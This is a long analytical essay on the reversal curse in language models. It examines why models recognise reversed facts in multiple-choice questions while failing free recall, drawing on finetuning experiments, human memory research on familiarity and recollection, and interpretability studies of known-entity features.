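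Calderon and colleagues address a related worry, that looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct direction and exaggerate the curse. A fact counts as encoded if the model can produce its object in some context, and the object is also the answer to the direct question. When the team repeated the analysis with all facts, reversed questions were still much harder in free recall, while the gap in multiple choice was much smaller or absent. This is a good answer to the worry about biased selection, but it doesn't test whether facts are stored in the reversed direction.

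### The order of real facts in training text

WikiProfile takes the order of a fact from a single Wikipedia article, but a model's training data may include the same fact in many other texts. An interview with Paterson or a history of Scottish pop could easily name him before the band. If GPT-5 was trained on such a text, the "reversed" question about him follows the order in that text, and a correct answer is not evidence that the model can reverse the fact.

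GPT-5's training data probably contains many real facts in both orders. GPT-5 produces 74% of these facts in reverse, whereas finetuned models almost never produce the reverse of a fact they were trained on in only one order. Exposure to both orders is the simplest explanation for the difference, though GPT-5's size or training may account for part of it.

Even the facts that GPT-5 can't recall in reverse may have appeared in the reversed order in its training text, but less often. How often a fact occurs in the training text seems to affect recall strongly. Calderon and colleagues use visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how common its facts are. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of its encoded facts from the most visited fifth of the pages, and 63.3% from the least visited fifth. A handful of sentences in the reversed order might therefore be too few for free recall but enough for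 the model to pick the right option in multiple choice. That success would then come from having read the fact in reverse, and would not be evidence that learning "A is B" teaches a model anything about "B is A".

The study reports the effects of popularity and direction separately, so it does not show whether the gap between direct and reversed questions widens for rare facts, which are less likely to occur in both orders. A better test would use a model whose entire training text is public, so that researchers could count how often each fact occurs in each order.

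### Ruling out options without knowing the fact

The reversed question about Paterson mentions three people from Friends Again who started a new band with him, and Friends Again is one of its four options. A reader who has never heard of any of these bands can rule that option out, leaving three.

A model could even pick the right option without knowing anything about Paterson. If it has learned that James Grant left Friends Again and founded Love and Money, it can answer from the mention of Friends Again alone. The direct question has no equivalent shortcut. Its options include Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were both in Friends Again, so neither can be the bassist who joined the former members. But the question doesn't name those members, so a model can rule out Grant and Kerr only if it knows which band they came from.

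The details that Gemini added to make a reversed question unique can have a similar effect. One example in its instructions is a film by the Manetti Bros., a pair of Italian directors, that premiered at the Rome festival. In free recall, their names narrow the search to their films. In multiple choice, only one of the four titles may be theirs, so a model that knows who directed it doesn't need to know where it premiered. The instructions warn against details that work as shortcuts in the open question, but whether a detail is a shortcut in multiple choice depends on the distractors, which Gemini wrote later.

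The scoring rules out most kinds of lucky guessing. A model that makes a new random guess each time has to get at least five out of eight right on both phrasings, and would do so for fewer than one fact in a thousand. A model that always answers "A" also fails, because the right option is in each position exactly twice. But a model that consistently picks one option, perhaps because it is the most famous band, will be right by luck for about a quarter of the facts, and the scoring will count all of those as known.

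Imagine that GPT-5 recognised only the facts it could recall, and had a consistent but uninformed preference for one option on all the others. Its multiple-choice scores would be

direct: 82.9% + 17.1% / 4 ≈ 87.2%

reversed: 74% + 26% / 4 = 80.5%

Guessing would narrow the gap from about nine points to seven, so it can't by itself explain why the gap disappears. Suppose that the wording of the reversed questions also lets the model rule out two of the three distractors, while the wording of the direct questions doesn't help it rule out any. The reversed score then rises to 74% + 26% / 2 = 87% and the gap closes, even though the model still recognises no facts that it can't recall.

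That is an extreme case, and in the one published set of options, a reader can rule out only one distractor without any knowledge. But the extreme case shows that equal scores in the two directions are weak evidence unless the options are equally hard. The smallest model, Gemma3-1b, offers an easy way to check whether they are. It encodes only 14.3% of the facts, so its answers about the rest should depend mostly on the wording of the questions and options. If it scores higher on reversed questions than on forward ones about facts it doesn't encode, the reversed options are probably easier to narrow down.

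Calderon and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of question score differently because they ask for different types of answer. Many direct questions ask for a date or a number, such as Furillo's batting average, and four similar numbers may be harder to tell apart than four names. The team therefore calculated the scores separately for people, places and other types, and found the same trends within each, so numbers and dates are unlikely to account for the result. But answers of the same type can still differ in how well known they are. The answer to a reversed question is often the title of the article, so it is well known enough to have its own page, while the answer to a direct question may be a person whom the article mentions once.

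### Rates for all facts and rates for the unrecalled ones

The published scores cover all encoded facts together, including the large majority that a frontier model can recall anyway. A high multiple-choice score could come mainly from those, so it doesn't by itself show that a model recognises the particular reversed facts it can't recall.

Overall scores do set a minimum. Take a model that encodes 1,000 facts, and suppose (these figures are invented) that it recalls 740 of them in the reversed direction and recognises 930 in multiple choice. Even if it recognises every fact that it recalls, that accounts for only 740 of the 930. The other 190 must come from the 260 facts that it can't recall, so it recognises at least 190 / 260, or 73%, of those. In general, if R is the share of facts recalled and M the share recognised, the minimum is

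(M − R) / (1 − R)

The true figure may be higher. Lin and colleagues found that models can get a multiple-choice question wrong even when they can recall the fact it tests. If this model missed 70 of the 740, it would have recognised all the other 260.

Some of the 190 may be lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing in the same way as for the invented celebrities lowers the 73% to about 64%. If the model can always rule out one distractor, the figure falls to 60%, and if it can always rule out two, to 46%. On these figures, a good deal of recognition without recall would remain even under unfavourable assumptions.

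The result is sensitive to the multiple-choice score, however. If the model recognised 805 facts instead of 930, the minimum would drop to 65 out of 260, which is the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score of 80.5% would therefore be compatible with no recognition beyond what the model can recall, even though it is higher than the recall rate of 74%.

Calderon and colleagues could replace this minimum with an actual count using the answers they already have, since they asked every model all ten questions about every fact. For each model, they could count how many of the encoded facts that fail both reversed open questions pass both reversed multiple-choice questions. They could usefully do the same for the direct questions, since a model may also recognise objects that it can't recall. If the rates in the two directions were similar, recognition without recall would be a general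 feature of how these models answer questions, and reversed facts would be one instance of it.

Such a count would show how often models recognise a reversed fact that they can't recall, but not how they do it. "Love and Money" is one of the options, and it comes before Bobby Paterson in the Wikipedia article. A model that reads the band's name among the options can therefore try to recall its bassist, following the order of the article.

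## Recognising a reversed answer by forward recall from the options

Calderon and colleagues conclude from their multiple-choice results that models have learned real facts in both directions. Lin and colleagues likewise treat their chat models' success with answer options as a counterexample to the claim that models miss the equivalence of A and B. Applied to the invented celebrities, the argument runs as follows:

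1. A model with no association from the description to the name would fail reversed questions in every format.
2. Chat models trained name-first do well on reversed questions with four options.
3. So these models have an association from the description to the name.

The evidence for the second statement is good, but "every format" in the first is too broad. A multiple-choice question puts Daphne Barrington's name in the prompt, and a model can recall her description from her name, which is the direction it was trained on.

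### Answering without a step backwards

Suppose a model has learned only to go from each celebrity's name to the description. One of Lin and colleagues' questions asks who directed "A Journey Through Time" and offers Daphne Barrington, Mallory Blackwood, Fallon Huxley and Cora Bellingham. The model could answer like this:

1. It reads the description in the question.
2. For each name among the options, it recalls the description it learned in training.
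3. It compares the recalled descriptions with the one in the question.
4. It gives the letter of the name whose description matches.

The model only has to recall descriptions from names. Comparing those descriptions with the one in the question should be manageable, since GPT-3 models reversed almost every fact when Berglund and colleagues put it in the prompt. It may be somewhat harder here because the recalled descriptions exist only in the model's internal activity, not as text.

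On the forum LessWrong, Berglund, Tong and colleagues explained how to test a chatbot for the reversal curse without allowing this shortcut. They advised first checking that the chatbot can name a celebrity's parent, then starting a new conversation and asking for the parent's child without mentioning the child's name. If Tom Cruise's name is in the conversation, the model can go from him to his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which is the easier direction. A multiple-choice question allows the same shortcut because the child's name is among the options. GPT-4 identified 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities but, given those parents, only 33% of the children.

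A model might also generate its own options. A commenter on the post, LatticeDefect, suggested that people recite a poem backwards by recalling a chunk forwards and then rearranging it. A model could similarly write down contexts in which the object occurs and pick the answer from them. This would fit the finding that thinking shrinks GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions.

Lin and colleagues hypothesise that models start from a name in the prompt. This is a version of forward recall from the options, so it weakens their case for knowledge in both directions. A model that answers this way treats "Barrington is the director" as an answer to "Who is the director?", but only after recalling the fact from Barrington's name. It doesn't need a path in its parameters from the film to her.

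None of this shows that the association from description to name is missing, only that success with options doesn't prove it is there.

### What the three explanations predict

The table compares forward recall from the options with the other two explanations, in their simplest versions. The last test is whether a model that picks the right description for a person also tends to pick that person's name when given the description.

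| Test after one-directional training | Stored but inaccessible | Pair familiarity | Forward recall from the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the prompt | Success: the name helps the model reach the reversed fact | Success: the right name and description have occurred together | Success: the name lets the model recall the description |
| Likelihood scoring | The right name is more probable than others, unless this test can't reach the fact either | Chance, if the signal arises only once the model has read both | Chance |
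| Name-first against description-first training | Success after both | Success after both | Success after both, unless recall starts only from names |
| Item-by-item correlation between the directions | Strong if both directions share one representation, otherwise weak | Strong | Strong |

All three explanations were proposed to account for success with the options in the prompt, so that result can't decide between them.

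### Scoring names that are not in the prompt

In likelihood scoring, a left-to-right model assigns a probability to "Daphne" in a candidate name before that word is part of its input. It can then use "Daphne" to predict "Barrington", but it has the full name only after it has scored every word of it. The model therefore cannot use forward recall from the options, and one that depends on it should score at chance.

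Berglund and colleagues ran such a test on the 30 name-first facts. For each fact, they gave the model ten new prompts containing the description and compared the average log-probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and two statistical tests found no significant difference between the two names in any of the 12 runs.

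In 11 of the 12 runs, the wrong names were slightly more probable on average than the right ones. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of roughly one in 35,000 and one in 29,000.

With only 30 facts per run, a small effect could go unnoticed. In the one run that favoured the right names, the difference was 0.28 with a p-value of 0.62, so the true effect could be as large as a roughly fourfold increase in a name's probability. Even that would be too small to explain the multiple-choice results. Given the spread in the data and assuming a normal distribution, the right name would then be more probable than a single wrong name about two times in three. Lin and colleagues' chat models picked the right name from four options about 70% of the time, though the comparison is rough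 because the models differ.

Comparing different names could also hide a small increase for the right name. The random names came from the finetuning data, which included people whose names the model had learned to write after a description. If some of these were used as wrong names, they had an advantage over the right name.

A better comparison keeps the name fixed and changes the description. Berglund and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, training Llama-7b on 30 variants of the sentence about Barrington. Afterwards, her name was about as hard to predict from her own description as from other people's. However, the result may not carry over to ordinary finetuning, because they used prompt tuning, which learns a short series of vectors to place before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

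Lampinen and colleagues' near-zero score on reversed questions also comes from likelihood scoring, but it does not rule out a modest reverse association. The wrong names that finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred belonged to a second group of celebrities, which it had learned about in both orders. The score shows only that any association from "A Journey Through Time" to Barrington was weaker than the model's preference for those names.

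This is still compatible with the view that the reversed fact is stored but inaccessible. Perhaps the model has the association but is strongly inclined to write other names, and answering with a letter avoids this problem. If so, Barrington's name should still be more probable after her own description than after someone else's, even if it is never the most probable name. The Llama-7b experiment found no such difference, but it covered a single fact. Repeating it with all the celebrities and ordinary finetuning would take little compute.

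Models can sometimes answer reversed questions under likelihood scoring. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. A model finetuned on these articles scored above chance on reversals of their facts, even though the wrong answers were true of other things in the dataset.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the articles gave the model an indirect route to the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get from eagles to birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. Each step follows an association in the direction it was trained, so the model doesn't have to reverse anything. This route isn't available for the invented celebrities, because they have only one fact each.

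### Similar scores in the two directions

After name-first training, Lin and colleagues' six chat models averaged 69% when picking the description for a name and 72% when picking the name for a description. Forward recall explains why these scores are close, since both tasks depend on recalling the description from the name, which is in the question in the first task and among the options in the second.

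A simple calculation shows how close they should be. Let r be the probability that a model recalls a person's description from the name without writing it down. If the question gives the name, the model needs only one recall and guesses when it fails:

accuracy = r + (1 − r) / 4

If the options are names, the model has more to work with. When it can't recall Barrington's description, it can still rule out every other person whose description it does recall. If recall succeeds or fails independently for each of the four names, then

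accuracy = r + (1 − r⁴) / 4

A score of 69% on picking descriptions implies that r is about 0.59, which predicts a score of 81% on picking names. The models scored only 72%. Either they don't rule out options in this way, or they recall less reliably from four names than from one. The similar scores therefore support forward recall only if the models don't fully use what they recall.

An r of 0.59 also looks low for models that almost always give the right description when asked an open question about a name. Forward recall can explain the results only if models recall much less reliably when they choose without writing anything down. Writing the fact down first helped the models pick descriptions, which gives this some support. It made them worse at picking names, but in that case they wrote only one sentence for four names.

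A fairer test would have the model write a sentence about each of the four people before choosing. If forward recall works, accuracy should rise nearly to that on open questions about the names. This would show that the model can answer this way, but not that it does so when it answers immediately.

Forward recall could also explain why the gap between directions disappears in the frontier models' multiple-choice scores. When a reversed question about Bobby Paterson lists Love and Money as an option, the model can start from the band's name instead of having to recall it from his. The model's reversed score should therefore be close to its direct score.

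Real bands are harder than invented celebrities in one respect. The name "Love and Money" may call up its singer, its albums and much else, whereas Barrington's name leads to only one description. But the question comes before the options, so the model can look specifically for a connection with Paterson when it reads the band's name.

Average scores can't show whether a model gets the same people right in both directions. Suppose it picks the right description for 21 of the 30 name-first celebrities and the right name for 21. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would get about 15 people right in both directions. If both depended entirely on recalling the description from the name, it would get the same 21 right each way. Lin and colleagues report only averages, so the actual overlap is unknown.

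A large overlap would fit forward recall, but it could also come from pair familiarity or from some facts being easier to learn than others. Changing the distractors would be more informative. If the model uses forward recall but can't recall the correct celebrity's description, it should do better when it can describe the three distractors, because it can rule them out. Pair familiarity, such as a vague sense that Barrington and the film belong together, shouldn't depend on what the model knows about a distractor such as Cora Bellingham. All the distractors would have to come from the training data, or the model could reject some of them just for being unfamiliar.

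### The failure after description-first training

Forward recall has more trouble with the facts that models learned description-first. In its simplest form, it predicts success for all four combinations of training order and question:

| Training order | The question asks for | The starting point for forward recall is in | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first | The description | The question | Success | Well above chance |
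| Name-first | The name | The options | Success | Well above chance |
| Description-first | The name | The question | Success | Near chance |
| Description-first | The description | The options | Success | Near chance |

The third row is especially hard to explain, because a model that has learned "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" should recall his name from the question and find it among the options. The model does recall the name when the question has no options.

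In the bottom row, the question gives Hawthorne's name and the options are four descriptions. The model could answer by forward recall from the options, recalling a name from each description and choosing the one that leads to Hawthorne's, but it evidently doesn't.

The other two explanations have the same problem. If a model stored every fact in both directions, or could pick the right pair just from having seen the name and description together, their order in training shouldn't matter. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues consider whether models simply choose the name that occurred with the description, and say the description-first results suggest this isn't the full explanation.

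Their hypothesis of a bias towards names repairs the forward-recall account by adding the rule that recall starts from a name whenever the prompt contains one. In both description-first rows, recall from that name fails.

Lin and colleagues introduced the rule to explain these scores, and on its own it does little more than restate them. It is more credible because it also fits the models' tendency to write the name first when they recall facts about real celebrities, and the similar results for book titles. Neither observation shows where recall begins inside the model.

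The rule also doesn't explain why the model doesn't recall Hawthorne's name from the description and retain it until the options appear. In these prompts the question comes before the options, so the model has read the whole description before it reaches any of the four names.

Models may recall different things at different moments. In ordinary text, a sentence about a person can continue in many ways, so it helps a model to recall what it knows about someone as soon as the name appears. When a description comes first, the model may not need to recall the name until it has to write it. In a multiple-choice question it writes a letter instead, so it never reaches that point. Researchers could test this conjecture by listing the four names without letters and asking a description-first model to reply with a name. Its score should rise sharply if the conjecture is right, but stay near chance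 if the presence of other names disrupts recall.

### Recalling four descriptions at once

Lin and colleagues' models usually answered with a set phrase such as "I choose option (A)", without first writing what they recalled about each person. To use forward recall from the options, a model would then have to recall something about each of the four people within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network over the prompt to produce the next token.

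A model can choose among four options in one pass. When Lin and colleagues told the original LLaMA2 chat models to reply with a letter straight away, the models answered 94.3–99.8% of the questions about real celebrities correctly. But the models could also identify all these celebrities from their descriptions, so they may have recalled one name from the question rather than four descriptions from the options.

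A transformer can do four recalls at once because each layer has, besides attention, a feed-forward part that processes every position separately with the same weights. In a comment on Berglund and colleagues' post, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sketched how a fact might be looked up. At the word "Cruise", attention brings in the preceding "Tom", and the feed-forward part responds to the combination by adding "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as a likely output. Attention in later layers then carries this information to where it is used.

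In this picture, the model looks up a fact at the position of the name. Four names occupy four positions, so the same weights can do all four look-ups in parallel. The look-up works in only one direction, because an entry that maps Cruise to Pfeiffer doesn't map Pfeiffer to Cruise. Nanda offered this as intuition, without an experiment on reversed multiple-choice questions.

Studies of how models answer multiple-choice questions show what happens next. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They found an attention head that moves information from the text of the correct option to the last position in the prompt. Other heads, which they call "correct letter" heads, use this information to attend to the matching label and copy its letter into the answer.

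Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching to find the point at which three smaller models choose an answer. They gave a model the same question twice, moving the right answer from, for example, A to B. While the model processed one version, they replaced its internal state at the last token with the state from the other version. If this switched the model's answer, the inserted state must have carried the choice.

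Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, chose an option mainly at layer 24, through a single attention head. A few heads in later layers then raised the probability of the right letter. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C or D and switched to the labels in the prompt only at layer 29. It seems to have selected a position in the list before identifying the label there.

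The same late layers mattered in a task that required no knowledge, where the prompt stated that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is and listed four colours. This suggests that these layers select and label an option whatever the source of the answer, and that any recall of facts happens earlier. Lin and colleagues cite other research linking the recall of facts to the middle layers. Recall from the four names could therefore finish before the model chooses an option, although nobody has checked both steps in the same model.

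Two further studies indicate which positions the selecting heads attend to. In *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), the line break after an option was usually the best place to read off how well that option fits, by which point the model has processed the whole option. The "decision heads" in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) attend mainly to the content of the options rather than their letters, and pass on the identity of the selected option. Because attention compares the last position with all earlier positions at once, these heads can weigh four options in a single step.

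So a model has the mechanisms to choose among four recalled descriptions, but these studies don't show that it recalls them. Lieberum and colleagues explicitly left the retrieval of knowledge for later work. Wiegreffe and colleagues' method would miss this recall because both versions of a question contain the same four options. A model that recalled something about every option would do so in both versions, so exchanging its internal states between them would show only which position it had chosen.

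A direct test would examine the model's internal state after each name in the list. If the model is using forward recall, the state after "Daphne Barrington" should contain information about her film, and the states after the other names should contain their descriptions. The model might not use this information, so researchers would also have to remove the description from the state, leave the name intact and see whether accuracy falls to chance. If accuracy stayed above chance, the model would have to be choosing on some other basis, such as a signal that the name and the description belong together.

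## Familiarity as an explanation of recognition

People often sense that they have met something before without being able to say what it is. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, describes seeing a man on a bus and being sure of having seen him before. The observer wonders whether the man is from work or television, and may eventually realise that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial feeling is familiarity. Remembering who he is and where they met is recollection, which Mandler calls retrieval.

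Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed thirty years of research on models in which people can recognise something in either way. In Mandler's version, the two processes contribute separately:

recognition = F + R − F × R

F is the probability that a person finds something familiar enough to accept it, and R is the probability that they retrieve it. Subtracting the product of F and R avoids double-counting the cases where both succeed.

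From the studies available in 1980, Mandler concludes that people with amnesia have trouble with retrieval but can generally still respond to familiarity. After reading a list that contains "table", they may not recall the word, yet they readily complete "ta" with "ble". They do badly at placing a memory, for instance when asked whether they saw an item ten minutes ago or the day before.

A chat model that can't produce Daphne Barrington's name but picks it from a list looks a little like such a patient. Perhaps it has only familiarity in the reversed direction. The comparison is loose because psychologists use "familiarity" for memory of a particular occasion. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, distinguish knowing that an animal is a dog from sensing that one has met this dog before. A model has no study session to remember, so its version of familiarity would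 be a signal that something occurred in the training text.

### Familiar names and familiar pairs

Familiarity with individual names can't explain the results for the invented celebrities. Lin and colleagues took all four names in each question from the same part of the training data, so the model had seen them about equally often. The model may still have learned some names better than others. But each name is the right answer to questions about that person and a distractor in questions about other people, so a model that always chose the most familiar name would score about 25%.

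Pair familiarity, a signal that Barrington and "A Journey Through Time" have occurred together, could help. This signal wouldn't include how they are related, so it would be the same whether she had directed the film or starred in it.

Mandler also applied his model to pairs, but in a form that wouldn't work here. He and his co-workers showed people random pairs of common nouns for three seconds each. They treated a pair as familiar if both of its words were, so a pair's familiarity is the product of its two words' familiarities. They estimated F at 0.63 for a studied word and 0.19 for a new one, which gives 0.63² ≈ 0.40 for a studied pair and 0.19² ≈ 0.04 for a pair of new words. People wrongly accepted 6% of the new pairs, close to the predicted 4%.

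If two studied pairs swap partners, each word is as familiar as before, so the swapped pairs also get 0.40 and only retrieval distinguishes them from the real ones. Barrington's film with Cora Bellingham's name is one such swapped pair.

Human experiments with swapped pairs suggest that familiarity is of limited use for this task. Yonelinas and colleagues report that memory for random word pairs usually depends on recollection, not familiarity. The exception is pairs that people learn as a unit, such as "cloud-lawn" understood as a yard for gazing at the sky. A sentence that identifies a named person as a certain director also combines two things into one, so a model might conceivably treat the name and the description as a unit. But the human evidence gives no reason to assume that the pair will be familiar to the model.

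### How one weak signal could produce the gap

If a model does have a signal of this kind, a large gap between its recognition and free recall doesn't require a stored fact that it fails to retrieve. The calculation below illustrates this, but nobody has fitted it to language models' answers.

The calculation borrows its assumptions from signal detection theory, which Yonelinas and colleagues use to describe familiarity in people. Every candidate answer has a strength that varies at random around an average. The strength of a wrong answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of the right answer follows the same distribution shifted up by a distance d′. The model chooses the strongest candidate. With m candidates, it is right with probability

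P(m) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The first factor gives the chance that the right answer has strength x, and the second gives the chance that all m − 1 rivals are weaker than that.

I take d′ to be 1.5 because this value roughly reproduces the score of one of the chat models.

 Someone who recognises 60% of the pictures they have studied and wrongly accepts 10% of new ones has a d′ of about 1.5.

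| Candidates | Right answer is the strongest | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 51% | 10% |
| 30 | 32% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

The signal is equally strong in every row, and only the number of rivals changes. The strongest of three rivals has an average strength of about 0.85, well below the right answer's 1.5. The strongest of 999 averages about 3.2, so the right answer rarely beats it.

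LLaMA2-13B-chat scored 70.3% when it chose among four names and 2.2% when it had to produce the name. On this calculation, 2.2% corresponds to choosing among just under 4,000 candidates, but only roughly, because the score for producing names measures word overlap. Both tests could therefore draw on the same weak signal, which is enough to pick out the right name from four candidates but not from thousands.

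### How many names compete

It isn't clear that thousands of names compete. The finetuning data contain only 60 celebrities, and the model wrongly answered the question about "A Journey Through Time" with one of them, Cora Bellingham. Finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash also preferred names it had learned to write in training. If the competition is mostly among those 60 names, a model with a d′ of 1.5 should produce the right one almost a quarter of the time, about ten times LLaMA2-13B-chat's score.

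One solution is to drop the assumption that all the competing names start out equally likely. The model was trained to write some of the names after a description, which could give them a large advantage in free recall. But free recall would then fail because the model is biased towards those names, and the number of candidates would have little to do with it.

Choosing the strongest candidate also requires comparing whole names, but a left-to-right model writes a name one token at a time. Pair familiarity can guide this process only if it raises the probability of "Daphne" before any of the name has appeared. If it does, likelihood scoring should detect the effect, and with a d′ of 1.5, Barrington's name should beat a random wrong name in 86% of comparisons. But Berglund and colleagues found no reliable advantage for the right name.

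Alternatively, the signal may arise only once the model has read both the name and the description. The likelihood result would then not count against the familiarity explanation, but the table would no longer explain the failure of free recall, because the model has no signal to compare before it writes a name. Pair familiarity could still explain only the multiple-choice scores, and this version has to be tested against the remaining evidence.

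### More options, or graded confidence

A single multiple-choice score can't show whether a model has a weak signal or recall that sometimes works. A score of 70.3% is consistent with a d′ of 1.5, but it is equally consistent with a model that identifies 60% of the names and guesses the rest. Yonelinas and colleagues make the same point about people, who can get identical forced-choice scores for entirely different reasons.

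Longer lists would help tell these explanations apart. With 30 names in the prompt, the weak signal predicts a score of 32%. A model that identifies 60% of the names and guesses among all 30 when it fails would score 61%. A model that uses forward recall and rules out every distractor whose description it remembers would score about 50%. Long lists may confuse a model for other reasons, so the experiment would need a control, such as the same lists with the facts in the prompt.

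Psychologists prefer another method, which uses yes/no questions and varies how readily people say yes. They plot the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted at each level of confidence. Familiarity produces a curve, while recollection, which either succeeds or fails, produces something closer to a straight line. When people had to tell studied word pairs from rearranged ones, the plot was a line, which is part of the evidence that they rely on recollection for that task. With a model, the probability of "yes" could stand in for confidence, and the false items would be celebrities paired with each other's descriptions. The test would also include the false pairs that Xu and colleagues' yes/no questions lack.

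### The order of training

Pair familiarity shouldn't depend on which part of a sentence came first. The results for facts that models learned description-first, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", are therefore a serious problem for this explanation. When the six chat models chose a name for these facts, even the best score implied a d′ of only about 0.25, compared with 1.5 for LLaMA2-13B-chat on name-first facts. Training on the description-first facts for twenty epochs didn't help, although repetition should make a pair more familiar.

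The results also contradict a version of this explanation in which a model finds a pair familiar only when it reads the two parts in the order of the training text. When the question gives a description and the options are names, the description comes first in the prompt, as it did in the training text for Hawthorne but not for Barrington. The model should therefore do better on Hawthorne, but it does far better on Barrington.

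A defender of the familiarity explanation could make the signal one-directional in another way. Reading "Daphne Barrington" might call up her film too faintly for the model to state it, but strongly enough to make her fit the question better than the other three options. This would explain the effect of training order. But it is a weak form of forward recall from the options, and pair familiarity was a distinct explanation because it needed no recall in either direction.

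### Words that people recall but don't recognise

The models' failure on description-first facts has a human parallel. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had people study 48 word pairs until, twice in a row, they could recall the second word of every pair when given the first. He then mixed the second words with new ones and asked which they had studied. On average, people failed to recognise 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled. They wrongly accepted fewer than one new word each, so they weren't choosing carelessly.

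Tulving and Thomson returned to this effect in 1973, and Mandler offers an explanation based on experiments he ran with Rabinowitz and Barsalou. If A is the first word of a pair and B is the second, recalling B means getting from A to B. Recognising B when it appears alone depends partly on getting from B back to A, which can fail even when A leads to B. In one experiment, people recognised 93% of the B words that led them back to A, but only 42% of those that didn't. The 42% is close to what Mandler's model predicts from familiarity alone.

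Lin and colleagues explain the description-first facts in nearly the same way, with the description as A and the name as B. The model can get from "Abyssal Melodies" to Hawthorne, but it can't get back when it starts from his name, so it doesn't recognise him as the answer. Le Voi and Rawles (1979) offered a competing explanation to Mandler's in *Backward recognition failure*. They reanalysed the data from these experiments and showed that a model based on fragmentation theory predicts a systematic pattern in them.

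The effect was much smaller in people than in the chat models. Tulving's participants failed to recognise about a tenth of the words they could recall, whereas the models' scores fell close to chance once the options appeared. This may be partly because people had an easier question. They only had to say whether they had seen a word, so they could rely on its familiarity when retrieval failed. All four names in Lin and colleagues' questions are familiar, so the models could fall back only on pair familiarity. Their scores suggest that they have little or none of it.

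### Recalling word pairs forwards and backwards

People mostly don't show anything like a reversal curse for word pairs, though they would if they stored pairs in one direction only. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, report that after studying a pair of meaningful words, people recall the first from the second almost as accurately as the second from the first.

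Similar accuracy in the two directions doesn't prove that they share one association, because a person could learn two separate links that are equally strong on average. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, compared mathematical models of memory and concluded that the correlation between the two directions is needed to distinguish the models. If a pair is a single unit, the pairs a person can recall forwards should also be the ones they can recall backwards. With separate links, they could know some pairs only forwards and others only backwards.

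For word pairs, forward and backward recall are highly correlated. According to Caplan and colleagues (2006), testing a pair forwards and then backwards gives nearly as consistent a result as testing it twice in the same direction. In *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning*, Rizzuto and Kahana reach a similar conclusion with a simulated network, which fits human data significantly better when its forward and backward strengths are highly correlated, as if the two words had blended into one unit.

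This symmetry has limits. Kahana and Caplan found that people recall groups of three words and longer lists better forwards than backwards. The relation between the words may matter too. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* describes 2019 work by Popov and colleagues suggesting that people keep separate forward and backward connections between words related in meaning, and can strengthen one more than the other. A person and the film they directed may be more like these related words than like a random pair.

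The chat models' free recall is very different from the human results for word pairs. When a celebrity's name came before the description in training, LLaMA2-13B-chat scored 95.6% when asked for the description and 2.2% when asked for the name. A blended unit that either half can bring back would not produce this gap. People and models may differ here because a person studying "cloud" and "lawn" can see both words and go over them in either order, while a left-to-right model reads each sentence in one order and learns to predict only what comes next.

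The chat models score similarly in the two directions on multiple choice. If those scores were also highly correlated across celebrities, that would be evidence against the models having learned a separate link for each direction.

### Signals for known entities

Language models contain signals that resemble item familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

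The team then examined the model's internal state at the last token of each entity's name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that state into a small number of active features, many with a recognisable meaning. Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, one feature responds to "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

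These features affect whether the model answers a question. When the team strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the chat version of the smaller model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than it normally would. Strengthening this feature could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. In one example, strengthening the known-entity feature instead made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

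The mechanism works partly through certain attention heads in later layers. These heads retrieve facts from the position of an entity's name, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduces this attention even for a known entity. The feature therefore seems to help control whether the model looks up a fact.

The features distinguish "12 Angry Men" from a title that doesn't exist, but they don't indicate whether a particular director is correctly paired with the film. In a question about the invented celebrities, all four names come from the same finetuning data and should be about equally familiar, so a known-entity signal couldn't pick out Barrington.

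It might, however, help to explain why training order matters. Ferrando and colleagues define a known entity by what the model can recall from its name, not by how often the name has occurred. After description-first training, the model has seen "Uriah Hawthorne" many times but can recall almost nothing from it. If his name still activates the unknown-entity feature, the heads that fetch facts may attend to it only weakly. Barrington's name, which the model learned in the other order, would not have this problem. Checking which features the two names activate would also show whether the signal tracks having seen a name or being able to recall something about it, since Hawthorne's name is frequent in training but prompts almost no recall.

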